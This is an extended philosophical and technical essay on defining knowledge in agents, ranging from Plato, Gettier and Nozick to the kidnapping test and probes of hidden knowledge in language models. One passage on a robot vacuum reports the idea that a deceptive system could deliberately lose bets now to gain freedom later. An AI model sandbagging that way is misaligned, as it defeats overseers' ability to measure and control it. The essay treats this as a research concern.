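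This division differs slightly from the one between general and particular facts. The walls of a maze determine where each step leads, so the transition probabilities include the maze's entire layout. An agent that can achieve many goals in the maze must therefore have something equivalent to a map of it. The theorems leave out anything that moves or changes. Virgo and colleagues do cover the present state of the environment, but they allow beliefs with hardly any content.

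Another objection is that the goals in the proofs are thinly disguised questions. Asking a robot to bet on whether a switch will work more than seven times in ten is close to asking it for the probability, so it isn't surprising that an agent which always bets well contains that probability somewhere. Richens and colleagues reply in part that their goals are simple navigation tasks with a choice at the start, and that other sets of tasks would probably work as well. This is plausible, since choosing between repairing a machine and fetching an engineer also depends on the odds. But a robot that only has to turn off one lamp may need very few probabilities, and nobody has shown that the tasks an ordinary animal or robot faces are varied enough to require a full set.

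The theorems don't show that the agent uses its model either. Suppose an engineer knows that the switch works 70 per cent of the time and writes a table of the best opening bet for every value of k, and a robot looks up its bets in that table. The best bet changes at k = 7, so an observer can recover the probability from the robot's choices, although the robot never calculates or predicts anything. Newell would presumably say that the robot knows how reliable the switch is, because attributing that knowledge to it lets us predict what it does. But Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it, and that it supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

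Poor performance does not prove that an agent has no model. Someone who knows the rules of chess perfectly can predict the result of any move and still lose almost every game. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with an accurate model may plan too badly to meet their standard, and that examining its internal workings might then reveal knowledge that its choices don't.

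## Luck, false belief and bodily fit: success without knowledge

An agent can do well without knowing anything relevant if it is lucky or its body happens to suit its environment. Philosophers have discussed lucky success since Plato, and some of their definitions of knowledge resemble the physical tests.

### The road to Larissa

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates compares a guide who knows the way to the city of Larissa with one who has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take. Socrates says the second guide is just as good as the first, as long as his opinion is correct. Meno wonders why anyone prizes knowledge above true opinion, a question philosophers now call the *Meno problem*.

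Socrates answers with the legend that the sculptor Daedalus's statues ran away unless someone tied them down. He says true opinions do only good while we keep them, but we soon lose them unless we tie them down by working out the reasons for them. Once tied down, they become knowledge and last.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The value of knowledge* describes the philosopher Timothy Williamson's modern version of this answer. If the road to Larissa takes an unexpected turn, a traveller who has only a true belief about the route may turn back, while one who knows the way is less likely to be misled. In *Knowledge and belief*, Williamson (2015) gives the similar example of a reporter who knocks on a politician's door and gets no answer. She will probably persist longer if she knew he was at home than if she only believed it and happened to be right.

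Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, doubt that knowledge explains such persistence. They discuss a visitor who knocks while the people inside keep quiet. If he has only a true belief that they are in, he may realize after a moment's thought that he inferred it badly. But some true beliefs will survive scrutiny, and those keep him at the door as long as knowledge would. He could also know that they are in and then forget, or talk himself out of believing it.

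The kidnapping test distinguishes an informed belief from a lucky one, even when both lead to Larissa. Suppose the road to Larissa is equally likely to leave town by the left gate or the right gate. One of the two travellers has asked a local who is always correct, and the other would believe in the left gate wherever the road was. If the left gate is correct, both arrive. Now suppose we move each traveller, just before he chooses, to a world where the road leaves by the other gate. The first goes from always arriving to never arriving, a loss of 1. The second arrives half the time with or without the move, so his loss is zero, like that of the machine that always aims at position 3.

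The kidnapping test handles Williamson's point about persistence less well. To measure persistence, we have to include environments with misleading turns in the road. A traveller who ignores such turns does better on the correct road. But if he is moved to a world where his road is wrong, he walks on, while a more hesitant traveller may turn back and still reach Larissa. So persistence increases the kidnapping loss whether or not it is reasonable. Someone who glanced at a map once and will never reconsider loses more than a sensible person who glanced at the same map. Williamson limits his claim to people whose minds are in good working order, because dogmatic beliefs can outlast knowledge, but the kidnapping test has no such limit.

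A further objection to any test over many environments is that it measures how reliably an agent succeeds, and reliability doesn't make any single success better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* reports an analogy by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, that a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. The kidnapping test is open to this objection. *The Value and Expected Value of Knowledge* accepts a similar conclusion, that knowledge has a higher expected value than mere true belief but isn't itself better. Reliability can also matter little to the believer, as when you need to know the time once and never again. But it matters a great deal to someone looking into Flint's shipping container, who wants to predict what an agent will do in future situations.

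### Justified, true and still lucky

On the traditional definition, you know something if it is true, you believe it, and you are justified in believing it. This excludes the traveller who would have chosen the left gate regardless. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that this definition doesn't exclude every kind of luck. He assumed that a justified belief can be false, and that you are justified in believing whatever you correctly deduce from a justified belief.

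In Gettier's first example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. From this, Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket without knowing it. His belief is true and justified, but he doesn't know that it is true.

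The kidnapping test can give the same result. Suppose Smith can bet on whether the successful candidate has ten coins. If we move him between worlds that differ only in the number of coins in his own pocket, the winning bet changes but his bet doesn't. If the worlds differ only in the number of coins in Jones's pocket, Smith's bet changes but the winning bet doesn't. His loss is zero in both cases, because his belief depends on Jones's coins, while its truth depends on his own.

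But this works only because Smith gets the job in every world we included. Suppose the president's assurances are correct 95 per cent of the time, so Jones gets the job in 95 per cent of the worlds we include. Moving Smith between worlds with different numbers of coins in Jones's pocket then produces a loss of 0.95 out of a possible 1. Smith's evidence is usually excellent, and an average over many worlds doesn't show that it misled him this time.

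The satellite tracker can be lucky in the same way. Suppose noise leads it to guess position 6 when the satellite is at 7, but a slipping gear turns the aerial to 7 and the message gets through. If such slips are rare, its kidnapping loss just before transmission is still about 0.89. Zagzebski argued that we can build a case like this against almost any definition that adds a condition to justified true belief. We start with a belief that meets the condition but is false through bad luck, then add good luck that makes it true. Such cases don't refute the kidnapping test, but only because it doesn't determine whether an agent knew something on a particular occasion.

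Williamson takes the failure of so many definitions as a sign that knowledge may be impossible to define as true belief plus something else. Similarly, all crimson things are red, but we don't expect to find another property that we could add to red to get crimson. He thinks we should instead explain belief as a state that resembles knowledge in its immediate effects on action. Other philosophers kept looking for the missing condition, and two of the best-known proposals make knowledge depend on the facts.

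### Belief caused by information

Dretske defined knowledge in terms of information instead of justification. As Jaeger (2004) states the definition, you know that a thing has a property if and only if the information that it has the property causes or sustains your belief that it does. A signal carries this information if the probability that the thing has the property is 1 given the signal and what you already know, but less than 1 given only what you already know.

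By this standard, a memory cell that matches a lamp nine times in ten carries no information that the lamp is on. Dretske gives three reasons for being so strict. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that one lamp is on and that another is on, each with probability 0.91, without carrying the information that both are on, since the probability of that might be only 0.83. Information could also disappear along a chain of copies, although no single step lost any. Finally, any threshold below 1 seems arbitrary. If you draw a ball at random from a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it is red before you look.

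In *Probability and information*, a commentary on the theory, Suppes called the requirement of probability 1 a mistake, though not a fatal one. The obvious worry is that hardly any real-world signal meets it. The kidnapping test needs no such threshold, because it measures how much performance is lost. In a task that requires two cells to both be right, two cells that are each right nine times in ten produce a smaller loss than two cells that are always right. But we can't tell from the size of the loss when good evidence becomes knowledge.

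The dependence also has to be lawful. Suppose a thermometer in your room reads 72°F, and the room next door happens to be at 72°F too. The thermometer carries information only about your room, because it would have shown something else if your room had been colder. The kidnapping test can separate the two rooms only if we include worlds where their temperatures differ. If we choose only worlds where they match, a heater controlled by your thermometer will seem to depend on both rooms.

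### Tracking the facts

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged chapter from his 1981 book, defines knowledge by what you would believe if things were different. You know a claim p if:

1. p is true;
2. you believe p;
3. if p weren't true, you wouldn't believe it;
4. if p were true, you would believe it.

A belief that meets the last two conditions *tracks* the truth. Both conditions concern only situations close to the actual one, not every conceivable world. Condition 3, called *sensitivity*, rules out Smith's belief about the coins. If Smith had carried nine coins, he would still have believed that the successful candidate had ten. Becker and Black describe the idea behind this condition as a capacity to tell the situation where p is true from others.

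Condition 4 requires more than that p is true and you believe it, because it also covers nearby situations where p is true and some other detail is different. In one example, a dictator has been killed and the first newspapers report it, but all the later ones falsely deny it. Everyone who sees the denials stops believing he was killed, but one person misses them all and still believes the first reports. Nozick holds that this person doesn't know the dictator was killed, because he would have stopped believing it if he had seen the later papers, as he easily might have.

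The table compares these conditions, and Dretske's, with the kidnapping test.

| Condition for knowledge | Nearest equivalent in the kidnapping test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | None | A tracker can have a large loss even when its latest guess is wrong |
| The agent believes it | The agent's internal state affects its score | The state need not be a belief |
| If the claim were false, the agent wouldn't believe it | The agent would have formed a different state in a different environment | Nozick considers only the closest worlds, while the test averages over a chosen list |
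| If the claim were true, the agent would believe it | The agent does well where it has been from the start | The test allows some failures |
| Information causes the belief | The score falls when the state comes from another environment | Dretske allows no errors |

Tracking also differs from kidnapping in that condition 3 concerns what the agent would have come to believe if the fact had been different, whereas the kidnapping test changes the fact but keeps the agent's existing state. Tracking therefore concerns how a belief forms, while kidnapping also concerns how the agent uses it. If we count the memory cell in the robot with the loose wire as a belief, and make it perfectly accurate, the cell tracks the lamp but the robot's kidnapping loss is zero.

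A well-known example shows how much both approaches depend on the alternatives. Henry sees a barn while driving. If the region is full of papier-mâché imitations that he can't tell from real barns, Nozick holds that he doesn't know it is a barn, because he might well have been looking at an imitation and would still have believed it was a barn. If the only imitations are in another country, he may know it is a barn.

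Suppose Henry wants to shelter in a barn if there is one and drive on otherwise. Half of the places he passes have a barn, and a share q of the others have an imitation. We let him look, then move him from a place with a barn to one without, or the other way round, before he can look again. His success rate is 1 − q/2 if we don't move him and q/2 if we do, so his kidnapping loss is 1 − q. This loss falls steadily as imitations become more common, whereas Nozick's condition changes from met to unmet once an imitation might have been there instead.

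Some cases require us to hold the method of forming a belief fixed. In Nozick's full book, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her that he was well, so she would believe it anyway. Under the revised conditions, all that matters is what she would believe if she used the same method, which is to look at him. The kidnapping test must likewise be restricted to worlds where she sees her grandson. Otherwise, her belief is the same in every world the test covers, and her loss is zero.

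### Knowing that it is a barn, but not that it isn't a fake

On a tracking account of knowledge, you can know one thing, correctly deduce a second from it, and still not know the second. Most people assume this can't happen, or in philosophers' terms, that knowledge is *closed* under known entailment.

Suppose you are reading a book. If you weren't, you would probably be cooking or asleep, and you wouldn't believe that you were reading. So you know that you are. It follows that you aren't floating in a tank while scientists stimulate your brain to give you the experience of reading. But if you were in the tank, you would still believe that you weren't, so this belief fails condition 3 and isn't knowledge. Closure fails because each claim has its own closest world where it is false, and the world with the tank is much further away than the one where you are cooking.

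Nozick accepts this result, which lets him agree with the sceptic that we can't rule out the tank while insisting that we know ordinary things. But it also means that Henry, in a region without imitations, can know that he sees a barn without knowing that he doesn't see an imitation, which sounds absurd when he says both together.

The kidnapping test produces the same pattern even if we keep to one list of worlds. Suppose 50 per cent of places have a barn, 49 per cent have nothing and 1 per cent have an imitation. When Henry has to say whether he sees a barn, his loss is 0.98. When he has to say whether he sees an imitation, he always says no, so his loss is zero, although he is right 99 per cent of the time. The loss measures how far his answers depend on the facts, so it can't measure how safe an answer is when he gives the same one everywhere.

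Dretske also rejected closure, but Jaeger argues that Dretske's own definition implies it. A signal that makes it certain that something is a barn makes it equally certain that the thing isn't an imitation. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* keeps closure within a tracking account by requiring your reasons to be sensitive to the fact that makes your belief true. The fact that Henry is looking at a real barn presumably makes it true that he isn't looking at an imitation, and his reasons are sensitive to that fact. The kidnapping test could adopt a similar rule if we first identified the fact that makes each answer true, but we can't identify it from a score alone.

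### What a false belief is about

Williamson imagines a pilot who knows that he is flying above the Atlantic, and then the same pilot after someone has put him in a perfect flight simulator without his noticing. What goes on in his head is exactly the same in both situations, and so is his belief, but in the simulator the belief is false, so he doesn't know it. A theory based on the actual position of the plane can explain why he has lost his knowledge, but it still has to explain why his belief is about the Atlantic and not about the simulator.

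In *Facts and Propositions* (1927), the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a chicken that stops eating a certain kind of caterpillar after bad experiences with it. He thought we could call this a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, because the behaviour is useful exactly when they are. J. T. Whyte developed the idea in *Success Semantics* (1990), arguing that the content of a belief is the condition that guarantees the success of the actions it produces, whatever desire it combines with.

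This content matches the peak of a performance profile. The tracker's profile peaks at whichever position it has guessed, so a guess of position 7 is about position 7 even if the satellite is at position 4. If the beam is wide enough to reach the neighbouring positions, the peak also covers 6 and 8, and the content is vaguer. The position-3 machine has a peak too, so it has something like a belief, but its zero kidnapping loss shows that this belief doesn't depend on the satellite. We can use the profile to identify what a state is about and the loss to check whether the agent's history has connected that state to the facts.

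The words "whatever desire" are essential. We can't tell what a robot believes from seeing it press a lamp's switch unless we know its goal. Suppose we can change the goal without changing the robot's memory cell. With the cell at 1, the robot presses the switch when its goal is to have the lamp off, and doesn't press it when its goal is to have the lamp on. Both choices succeed exactly when the lamp was already on, so the cell at 1 means that the lamp is on.

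The main objection is that success always requires more than one true belief. The tracker's message gets through only if the satellite is at position 7, the battery is charged, no storm interferes, and so on. If the tracker's guess about the satellite's position meant everything needed for success, it would also mean that the battery was charged. Adding a separate belief for each possible obstacle doesn't help, because no agent has beliefs about all of them.

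We can reply by comparing the agent's internal states with one another. Suppose the battery works 80 per cent of the time. Performance then peaks at 0.8 at position 7 when the agent guesses 7, and at 0.8 at position 4 when it guesses 4. Both guesses need the battery, so the battery doesn't distinguish them. The content of a belief is what it contributes to success beyond what the agent's other states would contribute in its place. This works for a tracker with ten separate guesses, but it will be much harder to apply to a brain, where changing one belief usually changes others.

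False beliefs can also be useful. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who has to jump a ravine to reach safety may do better if she wrongly believes that she can clear it easily. Her jump succeeds although the belief is false, so the condition for success seems weaker than what she believes. Considering other desires helps again, because if she also wanted to jump with a heavy pack, the same belief would get her into trouble unless the ravine really was easy to clear.

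### A body that suits its surroundings

In all of these examples, the agent's internal state helps by guiding what it does, but a state can also help directly. Over several weeks at high altitude, a climber's body makes more red blood cells, which carry oxygen. Suppose an acclimatised climber scores 80 on a mountain and a newcomer scores 40, while both would score 100 at sea level. If we move climbers between the two places, the loss is 40 on the mountain and zero at sea level, so the average loss is 20. Comparing in both directions doesn't cancel this effect the way it cancelled the tennis players' general skill, because extra red blood cells help much more on the mountain than at sea level.

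The problem is starker for a key and lock that have worn to fit each other over years of use, so that the key turns smoothly in that lock but sticks in others of the same make. The key's shape depends on its environment and its success depends on that shape, so the key has a clear kidnapping loss. Scrambling doesn't exclude such cases either. If we shuffle climbers' bodies among altitudes, some will be less likely to survive, so their blood contains semantic information about the altitude. Yet few people would say that the blood knows the altitude or that the key knows its lock.

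We could accept that these are cases of knowledge. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch argues that an organism's genes embody knowledge about its surroundings, even though nobody believes what they encode. He supports this by comparing parallel universes. A stretch of DNA that adapts an animal to its niche will be much the same in many of them, because selection removes most changes, while a stretch with no function will vary freely. We could make a similar comparison by imagining that evolution ran many times. This view fits Flint's wish to define knowledge without starting from believers, and it treats a genome and a textbook alike. But it makes knowledge so broad that we could find some in a region of the container and still learn little about whether anything there could use it for a new purpose.

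A second option is to require a representation, meaning a state that stands for a fact and can guide different actions. Success semantics suggests that we could test for one by changing the agent's goal and checking whether the same state still helps, without looking for sentences or pictures inside the agent. If the climber knows the altitude, she can raise a flag above 5,000 metres and lower it below, or do the reverse. Her extra red blood cells don't let her do either, unless she can sense how many she has. The worn key's shape helps it open its own lock more smoothly, but can't also help it keep that lock shut.

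This seems to me too strict for some simple agents if "can" means that the agent can change its own goal.

A bacterium that swims towards food has no separate goal to change, and neither does a plain thermostat. If we rewired either one, we would have to decide whether we had changed its goal or built a new agent.

The third option appeals to history. *Teleosemantics* holds that a trait carries meaning if natural selection favoured it because it correlated with something in the environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate this with a frog that snaps at small black spots. Selection favoured this response because such spots usually were flies, so a spot means a fly to the frog. If someone flicks a pellet past, the frog wrongly represents it as a fly. Dretske gives learning a similar role within a single lifetime. A structure in the brain acquires the function of carrying certain information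 while the animal learns, and a false belief occurs when the structure later fails to perform that function.

Teleosemantics, which bases meaning on history, and the kidnapping test can give different results for the frog. If the frog's response is wholly inherited, moving the frog to a pond where all the small black spots are pellets produces no kidnapping loss, as with the young starlings' inherited direction. But under teleosemantics, the frog's visual states still have meaning.

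Kolchinsky and Wolpert have two objections to using teleosemantics for their purposes. It applies only to things that undergo natural selection, so it is unclear how to apply it to non-living systems, protocells or organisms designed from scratch. It also makes meaning depend on the past, while they want to find it in how a system and its environment behave now. Two identical cells in identical surroundings would differ in meaning if one had evolved and the other had been made in a laboratory. A defender could answer that the designer's choices, or later learning, can take the place of natural selection. That would cover the designed cell, but someone examining an unfamiliar object in the container would still have to reconstruct its past.

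Selection history excludes the worn key, because friction shaped it and nothing selected that shape for matching the lock, but it excludes the climber less easily. Her ancestors' bodies presumably evolved to make more red blood cells when oxygen was scarce because this helped them survive, just as the frog's ancestors evolved to snap at spots because the spots were flies. To count the frog's response as being about flies without counting the climber's blood as knowledge of the altitude, a teleosemanticist must also require that the state guide behaviour.

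## Knowledge that is stored but never used

Requiring a state to guide behaviour excludes the climber's red blood cells, but it also seems to exclude an accurate map that nobody uses. Flint gave up his own definition because of such a map. A ship's crew survey a coastline and draw it correctly, but the ship sinks before anyone uses or shares the map. No task went better or worse because of the map, so there was no knowledge aboard under a definition based on performance. But a visitor to the ship could have watched the map taking shape, and Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that it was knowledge just because nobody used it later.

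A ship that sinks can still have a kidnapping loss above zero, because the loss is an average over what might happen. Suppose the crew will soon need to find the only safe harbour. With a map of the right coast they find it nine times in ten, and with a map of some other coast one time in ten. If the ship's chance of surviving until then is s, and a sunken ship scores zero, the loss is 0.8s. That is 0.4 for a ship with an even chance of surviving and 0.008 for one with a chance of one in a hundred, although their maps are equally good. The loss therefore combines how much the crew know with how likely they are to survive to use it.

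One commenter saw no problem, since the crew had acquired information and then lost it when they died. Flint replied that by his definition they had no knowledge to lose. He imagined a ship heading, unknown to its crew, into a storm that is certain to destroy it. In that case s is zero the whole time the crew is drawing the map, and so is the loss.

### The robot vacuum

Flint cares about the map because the same problem arises for a robot vacuum that has worked out a model of human psychology. If the vacuum still only collects dust, it would collect just as much among people who thought differently, so a kidnapping test based on cleaning would show no loss of performance. Flint says he would be concerned whether or not the vacuum acted on the model. The test could detect the model only once the vacuum was already using it.

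The commenter duck_master proposed testing for abstract knowledge by asking questions or offering bets. Flint agreed that bets are a good measure when available, but said a deceptive system could deliberately lose bets now to have more freedom later. He admitted that examining the system's internals instead might be impossible.

### The map and the recorder

A go-kart that records its sensor data but never steers by it shows no loss under the kidnapping test, and Flint had counted this in the test's favour. A commenter objected that the recordings should be judged the same way as the map. We could retrieve the hard drive and find accurate recordings on it, just as we could board the ship and find an accurate map. If it is strange to say that the map isn't knowledge just because nobody used it, it should be equally strange to say this of the recordings.

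The objection seems right. Both losses are zero for the same reason, so lack of use can't distinguish the sunken map from the go-kart. The commenter suggested that "containing knowledge" has two senses. The first is how much knowledge a region contains, whether or not any agent can get at it. The second is how easily a particular agent could extract it. The sunken map contains knowledge in the first sense, and the go-kart has little in the second, because its steering can't use what is on the drive.

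The commenter also noticed a difference of degree, in that you can read the next turn straight off a map, but with raw sensor data you first have to compute the shape of the course. The recorder's data is therefore harder to use, even though a hard drive in a go-kart is easier to reach than a map on the seabed. Another commenter, Chloe Thompson, wanted the definition to count only the difficulty of working out the answer from the record, and to ignore physical obstacles such as distance or a locked safe.

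### What a reader could do with it

We might say that the map is knowledge because of what a reader could do with it. In a comment on Flint's post, Charlie Steiner argued that this is why we feel so sure about the ship. We expect people to be able to read maps, so we count a map as knowledge before we have seen anyone use it. Steiner doubted that we could work this out from the positions of the map's atoms without getting odd results in some cases. We would also need a model of who is around to read it, described in terms of their beliefs and aims.

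This makes knowledge depend on an observer, and we have to decide how. If we weight the benefit to each reader by their chance of finding the map, a map on the seabed has almost no expected benefit, and we are back to the original problem. If we instead ask what a reader could do after finding it, the map counts, but so do the recordings, provided the reader has a computer and some time. The same map could also be knowledge to a navigator but only decoration to someone who has never seen one.

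This approach may suit the ship, but it is wrong for the vacuum, because Flint wants to know what the vacuum itself could do with its record. A psychologist could learn a lot about people from videos stored in the vacuum's memory, perhaps more than from a compact model in an unfamiliar format, even if the vacuum could not use the videos at all.

Chris Leong suggested looking for the simplest interpretation under which an object represents certain facts. This would avoid choosing a particular reader, and it would suit an inscribed artefact from space. However, even a simple interpretation may take impossibly long to carry out, as with a map in cipher.

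### Giving the agent a task that needs it

We could instead keep the agent the same and imagine giving it a different task. Psychologists have done this with rats. Lumen Learning's *Other Types of Learning* describes an experiment in which one group of rats explored a maze for ten days without a reward. On day 11 they began to find food there, and by day 12 they were as accurate as rats that had been rewarded from the beginning. They had evidently learned the maze earlier, when they had no reason to show it. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

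A strict kidnapping test would add another group of rats that spent the first ten days in a different maze and then found food in this one. Any advantage the original rats had over this group would come from knowing this particular maze, not from general practice with mazes.

To write the idea as a formula, let U_g be the expected performance at a substitute task g. The agent has stored knowledge of its environment if, for some permitted g,

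E[U_g(x(e), e)] − E[U_g(x(e′), e)] > 0

As before, x(e) is the internal state the agent formed in its own environment e, and x(e′) is a state formed in another environment, e′. In the ship example, we imagine that the weather is calm and the crew is ordered to sail for the nearest harbour. A crew with a map of the right coast will do better than one with a map of a different coast.

When we test what the agent knows, we must give it the same order whatever the coast is like. We can tell it to "sail for the nearest harbour", but not to "sail for the third inlet" if we chose the third inlet because the harbour is there, since the order would then supply the knowledge we were testing for. The agent also shouldn't be able to observe the relevant fact again before it acts, or it could use the new observation instead of what it had stored.

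The hardest limit to set is on how much we may change the agent. Suppose we install software that uses the go-kart's recordings to map the course and steer. The recordings now improve its driving, although the software contains nothing about this particular course. But if we allow software of any size and unlimited time, every correlation becomes usable for some task, including the imprint of light on a rock. The rock then counts as having knowledge again under the definition.

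One natural limit is to permit only the changes that the agent's ordinary inputs can cause. Hunger and thirst, for example, change what a rat looks for without any surgery. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke et al., 2025) describes rats that ignored food and water in a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty, but went straight to the right places when they were later put back hungry or thirsty. An order can similarly change what a crew looks for. Nothing we can show the go-kart makes it steer by its hard drive, so by this rule the crew have stored knowledge and the go-kart doesn't. But the knowledge belongs to the crew and their map together. An unmanned ship that plotted the same map automatically but couldn't steer by it would, like the go-kart, have no stored knowledge under this rule.

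Changing an agent's goal is harder when the agent has no input for setting it. The commenter who defined a map's knowledge by what a navigator can do with it ran into this problem. Moving the map onto the navigator's ship seems a small change, but if the navigator is on the other side of the world and wants to go somewhere else, we also have to change what the navigator wants. We might have to retrain a vacuum built only to clean so that it influences people. It could acquire its model of psychology during the retraining, in which case the test would have created the knowledge it was meant to detect.

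Even a permitted task may not reveal what an agent has stored. Lampinen and colleagues trained small language models on codebooks, each of which assigned a code to every one of 40 symbols. The models saw complete definitions, but for some codebooks the example messages never used certain symbols. After training, the models could recite a codebook's definition when given its name. They could also encode messages with the missing symbols when the definition was in front of them, but they almost always failed when it wasn't, although they had stored everything they needed.

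In another experiment, the researchers trained agents to find 15 of the 20 objects in a maze. The agents passed the other five many times on the way, yet were much worse at finding them when asked. Giving the agents a record of a relevant earlier journey helped considerably, but their performance was still far from perfect.

These models know the codebook for the task of reciting it but not for the task of using it. Success at one task is therefore good evidence that an agent has something stored, but failure shows only that the agent couldn't use it for that task. We could conclude that the vacuum has no model of human psychology only if it failed at a wide range of tasks that depend on one.

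### A chart in cipher

Both approaches need a limit on how much work the reader or the agent may do, so we could make that work part of the definition. Thompson's first attempt, which built on Leong's suggestion, measured the knowledge that a record r contains about a fact x as

K(x) − K(x|r)

Here K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x, and K(x|r) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given r. A chart contains a lot of knowledge about the coast if it lets us replace a long program with a short one. This measure applies to a single object, so we could use it on an inscribed rock without knowing the rock's history. But it would also count a dot placed on a map at random as knowledge if the dot happened to land in the right place, a consequence Thompson accepted.

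This measure fails when information is encrypted. Suppose the captain enciphers the chart with a secret key of 128 random bits. A program that contains the key and the deciphering method can recover the coastline from the enciphered chart, and it is only slightly longer than the deciphering method. The enciphered chart therefore gets a nearly perfect score, even if nobody has the key. Thompson withdrew the proposal after realising that it measured the length of a program rather than how long the work takes.

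Measuring knowledge by mutual information leads to the same mistake. Suppose there are 10,000 bits of uncertainty about the coastline before the survey. Once we have the enciphered chart, the coastline depends only on the key, so at most 128 bits of uncertainty remain, and the chart shares at least 9,872 bits with the coast. But without the key, the chart is useless unless the cipher has a weakness that offers a shortcut. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a computer that tried a trillion every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

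Xu and colleagues define usable information relative to the set V of methods open to the observer, which gives the right answer. If V contains only what a navigator can do without the key, the enciphered chart has almost no usable information, while the plain chart has 10,000 bits. Adding better methods to V can never make the navigator's best predictions worse. Usable information also can't be negative, because Xu and colleagues require that the observer can always ignore the record.

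The table compares several records of the same coast for a reader whose computer is assumed to be good enough to work out the coastline from a ship's recordings in less than a day.

| Record | Bits shared with the coastline | Usable within a minute | Usable within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chart | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sensor recordings | 10,000 | Almost none | 10,000 |
| Enciphered chart, key lost | At least 9,872 | Almost none | Almost none |
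| Key alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enciphered chart with its key | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Here the map and the recorder differ in how long they take to use, as the commenter suggested. The last two rows are a problem for Flint's original challenge, which was to test a single region for knowledge. If the captain keeps the key in a locket, neither the locket nor the chart alone contains usable information about the coast, but together they contain all of it. We may therefore have to examine a whole agent to find knowledge that isn't in any of its parts.

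*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also uses a version of the idea that applies to single cases, where the value can be negative. Suppose a navigator thinks there is an even chance of a shoal ahead. A chart that is right nine times in ten shows clear water, so the navigator lowers that estimate to one in ten, but the shoal is there. On this occasion, the chart was worth log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.3 bits, although it is worth 0.53 bits on average. Single-case values distinguish the occasions when a good chart helps from those when it misleads, which an average loss can't do.

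Finzi and colleagues separate structure from randomness by looking for the program P that gives the shortest total description of some data X, where P must run within a time limit T. It minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program, and they call its value for the best program *epiplexity*. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given that program, which they call *time-bounded entropy*. They prove that, for any observer with realistically limited computing time, a long string generated from a short secret seed by a cryptographically secure method has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and hardly any epiplexity. An enciphered chart looks much like such a string to someone without the key. The proof requires a generator whose output no efficient program can distinguish from true randomness, and nobody has proved that one exists.

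Their division also helps with a question Flint asked Leong. A random string and a description of the laws of physics might both need long programs, so why does only the description give its reader power over the world? In these terms, a random string has no structure to learn. But epiplexity describes the data, so it doesn't tell a vacuum's owner about the vacuum. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) applies the term to an agent, but its ideal measure is the mutual information between the agent's internal state and the structure of its environment. By that measure, an agent that had stored an encrypted chart and lost the key would again get nearly the highest possible score.

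V should contain whatever the vacuum's own machinery can do, but the limits of that are unclear. A vacuum that runs a powerful learning program every night might turn its videos of people into a model of human psychology within a month. A limit on computation therefore has to account for both what the agent has already worked out and what it could work out in the time available.

### Looking inside

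Flint hoped to find knowledge by inspecting a system's internals, and researchers can partly do this with language models. In 2025, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues asked in *Inside-Out* whether such models encode more facts than they express. A language model produces text by giving a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called *hidden states*, which its users never see.

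Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by how well a model ranks answers. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible but wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Knowledge is *external* if the scores come from the model's word probabilities, and *internal* if they can also come from its hidden states. A model has *hidden knowledge* if some internal method gives a significantly higher result than every external one.

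In one example, the researchers asked which company makes the Volvo B58 bus. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Scored by the probability that the model would produce each answer, "Volvo" ranked above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so the model's external knowledge was 3/8. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was correct and used its probability of saying yes as the score, the result was 5/8. Scores from the model's hidden states ranked the correct answer higher in all eight pairs.

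The full study covered three models with seven to nine billion adjustable numbers each, and about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers. The researchers drew 1,000 answers to each question from each model, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct. To score the answers from the model's hidden states, the researchers trained a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and converts that sum into a probability that the answer is correct.

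The probe found more knowledge than any external method for all three models and all four kinds of question, by an average of 40 per cent. The gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts. Choosing answers with the probe raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have reached 32 per cent if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

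The probe could hardly have supplied these facts itself. It was trained on 2,000 other questions, with overlaps removed, so it had no chance to learn who made a particular bus. Lucky guessing is also unlikely. For the questions about spouses, the models produced more than 200 different answers per question on average, so a random ranking would seldom have put the right one first.

But a probe also has its own set of methods V for extracting information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that hidden states can contain a lot of information about a fact in a form that linear methods can't use. A linear probe can therefore miss knowledge that the model's later, more complicated steps could extract. It can also detect information that the model never uses, like the contents of the memory cell in the robot with the loose wire. And the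 probe is only tested on recognising the right answer when someone supplies it, which is easier than producing it.

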